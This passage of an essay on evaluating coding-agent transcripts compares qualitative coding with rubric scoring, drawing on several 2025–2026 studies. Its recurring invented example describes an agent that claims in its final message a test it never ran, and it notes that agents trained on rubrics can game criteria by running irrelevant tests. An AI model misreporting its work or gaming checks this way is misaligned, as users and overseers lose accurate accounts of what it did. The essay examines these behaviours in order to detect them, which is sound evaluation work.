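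It can also test a label for the critical failure step. If step 4 was decisive, deleting the agent's guess about timezones should let many of the resumed runs succeed. The researcher shouldn't replace the guess with the correct diagnosis, because adding that diagnosis at almost any step before the commit would make the run succeed.

However, resuming one transcript 40 times gives evidence about only one situation, so the researcher needs to repeat the test on many transcripts. The files and the environment also have to match the edited history, or the agent may respond to the inconsistency. If the researcher edits the agent's reasoning text and the agent then behaves differently, such text can influence what the agent does, but the original text may not have been the reason for the original action.

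### Repairing the system

Developers mainly want to know whether a repair works. Cemri and colleagues noticed that one of ChatDev's agents sometimes ended a discussion without the agreement of the agent playing chief executive. They gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. In a second repair, they added a check that the program met the task's overall goal, and the success rate rose by 15.6%.

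The second repair is the closest real evidence for the date-parser theory. ChatDev's existing checks were often superficial. One chess program passed review because it compiled, but nobody had tested it against the rules of chess, and it failed when run. If agents stop at the first check that passes, a more demanding check should help, and it apparently did.

Both figures are probably percentage points, since three more successes in 32 tasks would be a gain of 9.4 points and five more would be a gain of 15.6. But Cemri and colleagues say that the benchmark, ProgramDev, has only 30 tasks. One attempt at each of 30 tasks couldn't produce either figure, whether as percentage points or as a relative increase, so the researchers may have used a slightly larger version of the benchmark.

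With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the improvement. If a repair has no real effect, a task whose result changes is as likely to get worse as better. Even if no task got worse, chance alone would produce three improvements out of three changes one time in 8, and five out of five one time in 32. The evidence is therefore weak for the first repair and only suggestive for the second.

It is also unclear what the first repair changed. Cemri and colleagues describe it in one place as a change to the workflow and in another as an improvement to the role specifications alone. These might be the same edit, but the first description suggests a theory about who ends a discussion, and the second suggests one about unclear instructions. Disobeying a role makes up only 1.5% of failures in the whole MAST dataset. Unless it is much more common in ChatDev, the repair must have helped in some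 other way as well.

Coding the runs before and after a repair helps to settle such questions. If the date-parser theory is right, both weak confirmations and failures should become rarer after the repair. Cemri and colleagues compared failure modes this way to see which ones their changes reduced and what trade-offs resulted. The comparison is much harder to interpret when a repair changes everything at once. Jha and colleagues replaced their agents' whole architecture and report a sevenfold average gain in a measure of consistent accuracy, but the gain can't be credited to fixing any single failure mode.

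A successful repair doesn't prove that the theory behind it was right, because a good final check catches mistakes whatever caused them. A failed repair doesn't refute the theory either if the agent ignored the new instruction. A useful control is to replace the check with a step of similar length that checks nothing, such as asking the agent to restate the task. If the success rate rises as much as it did with the check, the extra step helped for some reason other than verification.

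## Qualitative accounts and numeric rubric scores

After repairing an agent, a team usually wants a number that shows whether the agent improved overall. The frequency of one failure mode doesn't show this, because a repair can make something else worse. Many teams therefore score every run on a rubric, a fixed list of criteria that each get a number or level.

### Equal totals and a hundred runs

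The table scores the date-parser run on five criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. Run D is another invented attempt at the same task. Its agent runs the failing date test, finds that the parser tries the month first, and starts a fix. The file still has a syntax error when the agent has one step left, so it uses that step to explain why the test fails and warn that the fix is unfinished.

| Criterion | Date-parser run | Run D |
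|---|---|---|
| Finds the relevant code | 2: reads the parser at step 3 | 1: opens six unrelated files first |
| Identifies the cause | 0: blames timezones | 2: names the order of the date formats |
| Leaves a file that loads | 2: repairs the missing import | 0: leaves a syntax error |
| Tests the change | 1: checks that the file loads, then runs the wrong tests | 0: runs nothing after the edit |
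| Reports its work accurately | 0: claims a test it never ran | 2: says what is unfinished |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The first user will think the bug is gone, while the second could finish the repair in a few minutes. The agents also need different fixes, but their total scores are equal. Five criteria with three levels each allow 243 combinations of scores, and 51 of them add up to 5.

Publishing all five scores would distinguish these two runs but would still leave out much of the coded account. The testing score of 1 covers both a useful import check and an irrelevant test. No score shows that the agent corrected mistakes that produced errors and stopped checking once something passed.

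The scores become much more useful with a hundred runs. Suppose the team changes the scaffold so that it runs the user's named test after every edit, then scores 50 runs from before the change and 50 from after it.

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the relevant code | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Identifies the cause | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Leaves a file that loads | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Tests the change | 0.8 | 1.5 |
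| Reports its work accurately | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.1 | 7.2 |

If totals have a standard deviation of 2 in each group, the gain of 1.1 points has a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.9. The table also shows that the gain came from testing and reporting, and that agents are hardly any better at finding causes. Getting these results from a hundred coded accounts would require counting something. Counting open codes wouldn't be enough, because a missing code can mean either that the behaviour was absent or that the coder didn't think to record it. A rubric avoids this ambiguity because someone has to decide on every criterion for every run.

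### The case for rubrics

A rubric makes comparison easy. It also lets a team declare its criteria before seeing the results, so the team can't later decide that the criterion its preferred agent did well on matters most.

Rubrics also take little human time to apply once the criteria are clear, if a model does the judging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 yes/no judgements, 843 of them on coding-agent transcripts that averaged 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people agreed on 90.4% of all the judgements, with a kappa of 0.81. On the transcripts, the best judge model, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria that were met and on those that weren't. The human groups averaged 90.5% against the final labels, so the best model was nearly as accurate as trained people.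 The human labels took about 500 hours to produce, or 12 minutes each.

These results are for well-written criteria, since Peng and colleagues had removed any that were subjective, combined several conditions or couldn't be checked from the evidence. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 72% on criteria about tool use. In an example based on a real case, the criterion required an assistant not to repeat its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about the hidden rule behind the refusal, and the judge passed it because it had refused.

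Scores can be meaningfully tracked over time only if the judge stays the same. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) scored three research agents on 931 criteria with two judges. OpenAI's agent met 62% of the weighted criteria according to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% according to Gemini 3 Flash. That gap is larger than the lead of Google's agent over OpenAI's, which was 7 points with one judge and 4 with the other. The lead was statistically significant only with the Claude judge. In the original benchmark, which used an older judge, OpenAI's agent scored slightly higher than Google's.

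### The case against rubrics

A team that writes its criteria before reading any transcripts can only include behaviour it expects. The five-criterion rubric has no criterion for an agent that commits a bad fix and leaves a misleading project history. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, points out that telling judges what to look for also lets them ignore everything else. It cites a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, some possible standard of quality is uncorrelated with the scores. That standard may be one that nobody holds, but a list that works for one kind of task may still miss most of what matters in another.

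Halo effects are a problem even when the criteria are good. A grader who is annoyed by the false claim at step 12 of the date-parser run might also mark down its testing and its edit, so that a single fault lowers the total from 5 to 3. Rao and Callison-Burch try to prevent this by asking the judge about each criterion in a separate call, and *RubricEval* (2026) reports that judging criteria one at a time is more accurate than judging a whole checklist. Even with separate calls, the judge reads the same confident final message each time, so that message can still influence every score.

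Adding up the scores assumes that points are interchangeable. In the rubric above, an agent can misreport its work completely and still get 8 out of 10 if it does everything else well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for agent benchmarks gave more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing five expert personas judged which criteria were essential, so in some of the 10 cases the model may have been wrong and the rubric's author right.

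Scores can also become targets. If a developer trains an agent to satisfy "runs a test after editing", the agent can earn the point by running the currency tests, so the rubric rewards the behaviour it should discourage. One system in Chen and colleagues' survey keeps adding rules during training to penalise the tricks its model learns, but this helps only after someone or something has noticed the trick.

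### The case against qualitative accounts

Qualitative accounts are slow to produce and depend on the analyst. Someone who has spent years debugging test suites will notice the wrong test file at step 9, while a specialist in user interfaces might write mostly about the final message. Two such accounts are hard to combine because the analysts were answering different questions.

Selective quotation is the most serious problem because readers may be unable to detect it. An analyst could quote steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 of the date-parser run to describe a methodical agent that reads before editing and repairs its own mistakes, or steps 4, 9, 10 and 12 to describe a careless one, and every quotation would be genuine. Analysts can reduce this risk by stating how many runs they searched, how they chose which to quote, and how many contradicted their account. A rubric protects better against selective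 quotation because a grader has to apply the same criteria to the careless steps and the careful ones.

### Lawyers' preferences and rubric scores

The most direct recent test of rubric scoring is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored one document of each level on an expert-written rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers made about 1,500 judgements of each kind.

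| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Higher-quality document comes out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The two accuracy measures differ widely. The rank correlation pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task before ranking its three quality levels, so the ranking can be nearly perfect even if each judgement is only slightly reliable. Individual preferences were right only two-thirds of the time. The rubrics did little better than chance, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

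Length complicates this result because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance is associated with length. If all of that were bias, the lawyers' success rate would fall to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. It probably isn't all bias, since a thorough legal analysis takes more words. The prompt also set quality through features such as nuance and depth of analysis, which the task rubrics weren't written to measure.

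When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the better documents earned more points but lost much of that advantage to deductions. Removing the deductions made its scores follow the intended order much more closely, which illustrates the problem with adding unlike things together.

The study supports checking rubric scores against experts' overall judgements, but it provides less evidence about qualitative coding. A preference is a quick choice without a written reason, so a developer can't tell from it what to fix. The lawyers also judged finished documents, and comparing two long transcripts would take much longer than two minutes.

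### Rubrics written without seeing any answers

A poor rubric can make a model judge less accurately than it does without one. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers, either without a rubric or with one that the same model had written. Naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Chen and colleagues' survey repeats this result. Another test, PPE, consists of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

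| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Rubric refined on sample answers | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the question alone gave worse results than no rubric in all four comparisons. Showing the model eight sample answers first made up most of the loss, but beat using no rubric in only one comparison. The refined rubrics did best in all four. To make them, Shen and colleagues had a model split any criterion that more than two of the eight answers satisfied, because a criterion that most answers meet can't be used to tell them apart. They also removed duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers,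 and gave less weight to criteria that tended to agree with each other.

Both judges are old models. Self-written rubrics also don't always do harm. In *RubricBench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to 46.7% with rubrics it wrote itself, and to 73.4% with rubrics written by people, so who wrote the rubric mattered far more than whether the judge had one.

### Teachers' comments and teachers' scores

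A small study of lesson design shows that comments can reveal differences between systems that a rubric barely distinguishes. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems that write learning activities for mathematics and science. One used a single simple prompt, one passed the work along a chain of specialised agents, and one had three agents write drafts and criticise each other's. Twenty teachers rated activities from all three systems on four criteria, worth up to 11 points in total.

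The collaborating agents averaged 10.05, the single prompt 9.55 and the chain 9.05. The difference was statistically significant only on the active learning criterion. In their written comments, however, the teachers strongly preferred the collaborating agents' activities, which they called more creative, more relevant and more ready for classroom use.

The rubric was unlikely to detect this. An average score of 10.05 out of 11 leaves almost no room for a better system to score higher, and none of the four criteria covers creativity. The teachers could mention it in their comments, but Wang and colleagues both built the systems and summarised the comments, so they could have read them selectively. They could have checked their summary by having someone sort the comments into positive and negative without knowing which system each one referred to. The study also concerns finished activities,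 so it is only indirect evidence about transcripts.

### Criteria drift

People often discover what they want from an agent while grading it. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Graders need criteria to judge outputs, but they revise those criteria as they judge.

Suppose a grader gives 2 points for testing whenever an agent runs a test that passes. After fifty runs, they come across the date-parser run and decide that an irrelevant test deserves only 1. The new reading is better, but the earlier scores still follow the old one. If the first fifty runs came from agent A and the next fifty from agent B, and the two behaved identically, with 20 runs each relying on an irrelevant test, B's average for testing would still be 0.4 points lower. Grading the agents' runs in random order would replace this systematic difference with random noise, but the scores would still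 be inconsistent.

A rubric written before anyone has read a transcript is therefore best treated as a draft and, like a codebook, revised on a development sample and frozen before fresh runs are scored. The team can still declare its criteria before those runs. Forbidding changes would keep the scores consistent but preserve a definition that the graders know is wrong. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with this approach, since models also wrote better criteria after seeing some answers.

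### Turning codes into criteria

Open coding is a good source of criteria because the codes already describe things that happened. The table turns four findings from the date-parser run into yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" is always the good answer.

| Code or category | Criterion | Date-parser run |
|---|---|---|
| Names a cause without seeing the test fail | Did the agent observe the reported failure before its first edit? | No |
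| Accepts weak confirmation | Before treating its change as working, did the agent run a check that the original bug would fail? | No |
| Reports a check it did not run | Does the transcript contain every check that the final message mentions? | No |
| Corrects course after an explicit error | Did the agent change its approach after each error message? | Yes |

These questions are stricter than "tests the change", and running the currency tests wouldn't satisfy any of them. They also need a third answer, because an agent that sees no error messages has no chance to correct course, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be a fair score. Rao and Callison-Burch provide a "cannot assess" option and let researchers choose how to count it. A run with three yeses and one criterion that doesn't apply scores 100% if the researcher skips that criterion and 75% if they count it as zero, so the written rubric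 should state which method to use.

### Trace2Eval

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, derived a rubric from qualitative material on a larger scale. They analysed the reasons people gave for preferring one coding agent's product to another's. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned missing or complete functions, 33.8% mentioned whether the program ran, and 4.6% mentioned the effort needed to repair it. Experts used these concerns to settle on 11 criteria, each scored from 0 to 2. They weighted the criteria by how much they judged each kind of defect would matter to a user, not by how often people mentioned it. This is sensible because people may rarely mention a serious problem that rarely occurs.

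Two people then scored products independently, and the team reworded the score descriptions where the two disagreed. Next, a third person set a reference score for each criterion by looking at the product and at both colleagues' scores and reasons. Finally, the team rewrote the judge model's instructions over several rounds to bring its scores closer to the reference, without changing the criteria or weights.

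Shi and colleagues write that they refined the rubric until the two people agreed closely, but on 56 products the weighted average kappa between them was only 0.34, and between the judge and each person it was 0.14. They emphasise a more flattering figure: the judge and the reference agreed 93.0% of the time on whether a criterion deserved more than zero, compared with 92.9% for the human scorers. That judgement is much easier than choosing between 1 and 2, especially if few products deserve a zero. Kappa can also be low because scores hardly vary. On readability, for example, the two people's kappa was 0, although both were always within one point of the reference. The rubric is probably adequate for spotting unusable products, but not for ranking good ones by small differences.

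Shi and colleagues also took 19 combinations of model and scaffold, gave each one feedback based on the rubric, and let it revise its work. Scores rose by an average of 10 points out of 100. Since the same rubric supplied the feedback and measured the result, some of this gain may come from satisfying the rubric without helping a user. In the models they also tested without feedback, revising produced smaller gains, so the feedback did influence the work. In one case, a browser check confirmed that a placeholder page had become a usable interface. Even so, many individual scores fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Claude Code scaffold had the largest average gain, 19 points, but scored lower after revision on 31 of 129 tasks.

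The rubric scores finished products, not transcripts. The date-parser agent would lose points for the unrepaired bug, but none of the 11 criteria covers the false claim in its final message. A team that wants to score an agent's conduct has to draw its criteria from transcripts.

### Looking for what the rubric misses

New models and tasks bring new behaviour, so even a rubric based on open codes goes out of date. A team can check for gaps before each major release:

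1. Draw 30 random runs and open-code them without looking at their scores or the rubric.
2. Match each code to a criterion. Those left over are candidates for new criteria.
3. Give an expert pairs of runs with clearly different totals and ask which is better, again without showing the scores. Where the expert prefers the lower-scoring run, write down why and code the reason.
4. Add or reword criteria, give the rubric a new version number, and rescore any older runs that will appear in a comparison.

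The third step uses preferences to find problems with the weights that open coding alone could miss. An expert would probably prefer Run D to a run with a total of 6 that ended in a false report. If experts often make choices like this, the team should give accurate reporting more weight or report it separately from the total.

If rescoring every old run is too expensive, the team can score the same 50 runs with both versions of the rubric and publish the difference, so that readers don't mistake a change in the rubric for a change in the agent. Criteria that every run now meets no longer help to compare agents, but they are worth scoring separately from the total, to catch an old fault if it returns.

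### What a number loses, and which should lead

The category "accepts weak confirmation" includes a condition, an action and a consequence, but a yes/no criterion based on it records only the answer. A "no" for the date-parser run doesn't record that an easy test was available, that the agent stopped after it passed, or that the user received a false assurance. The borderline run with the date 05/05/2025 gets the same "no". Averaging the scores also hides which failures occurred together. Storing each score with the step number, a short quotation and any disagreement between graders lets a later reader recover some of this information.

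Qualitative reading should come before scoring when a team has a new agent or a new kind of task, because nobody yet knows which criteria matter. It should also come first when a score changes for no obvious reason. If the average testing score falls after an update, more scoring will only confirm the fall, but reading twenty of the affected runs may show that a tool has stopped returning test output.

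Rubric scores should be the main evidence when the criteria are stable and the question is how much or how often, as in choosing between two agents or checking that a release hasn't made anything worse. They also suit large collections of runs, if people have checked the judge on similar material. Rare, severe incidents are an exception. If one run in a thousand deletes a user's data, the average score will hardly change, and someone needs to read that run from the beginning.
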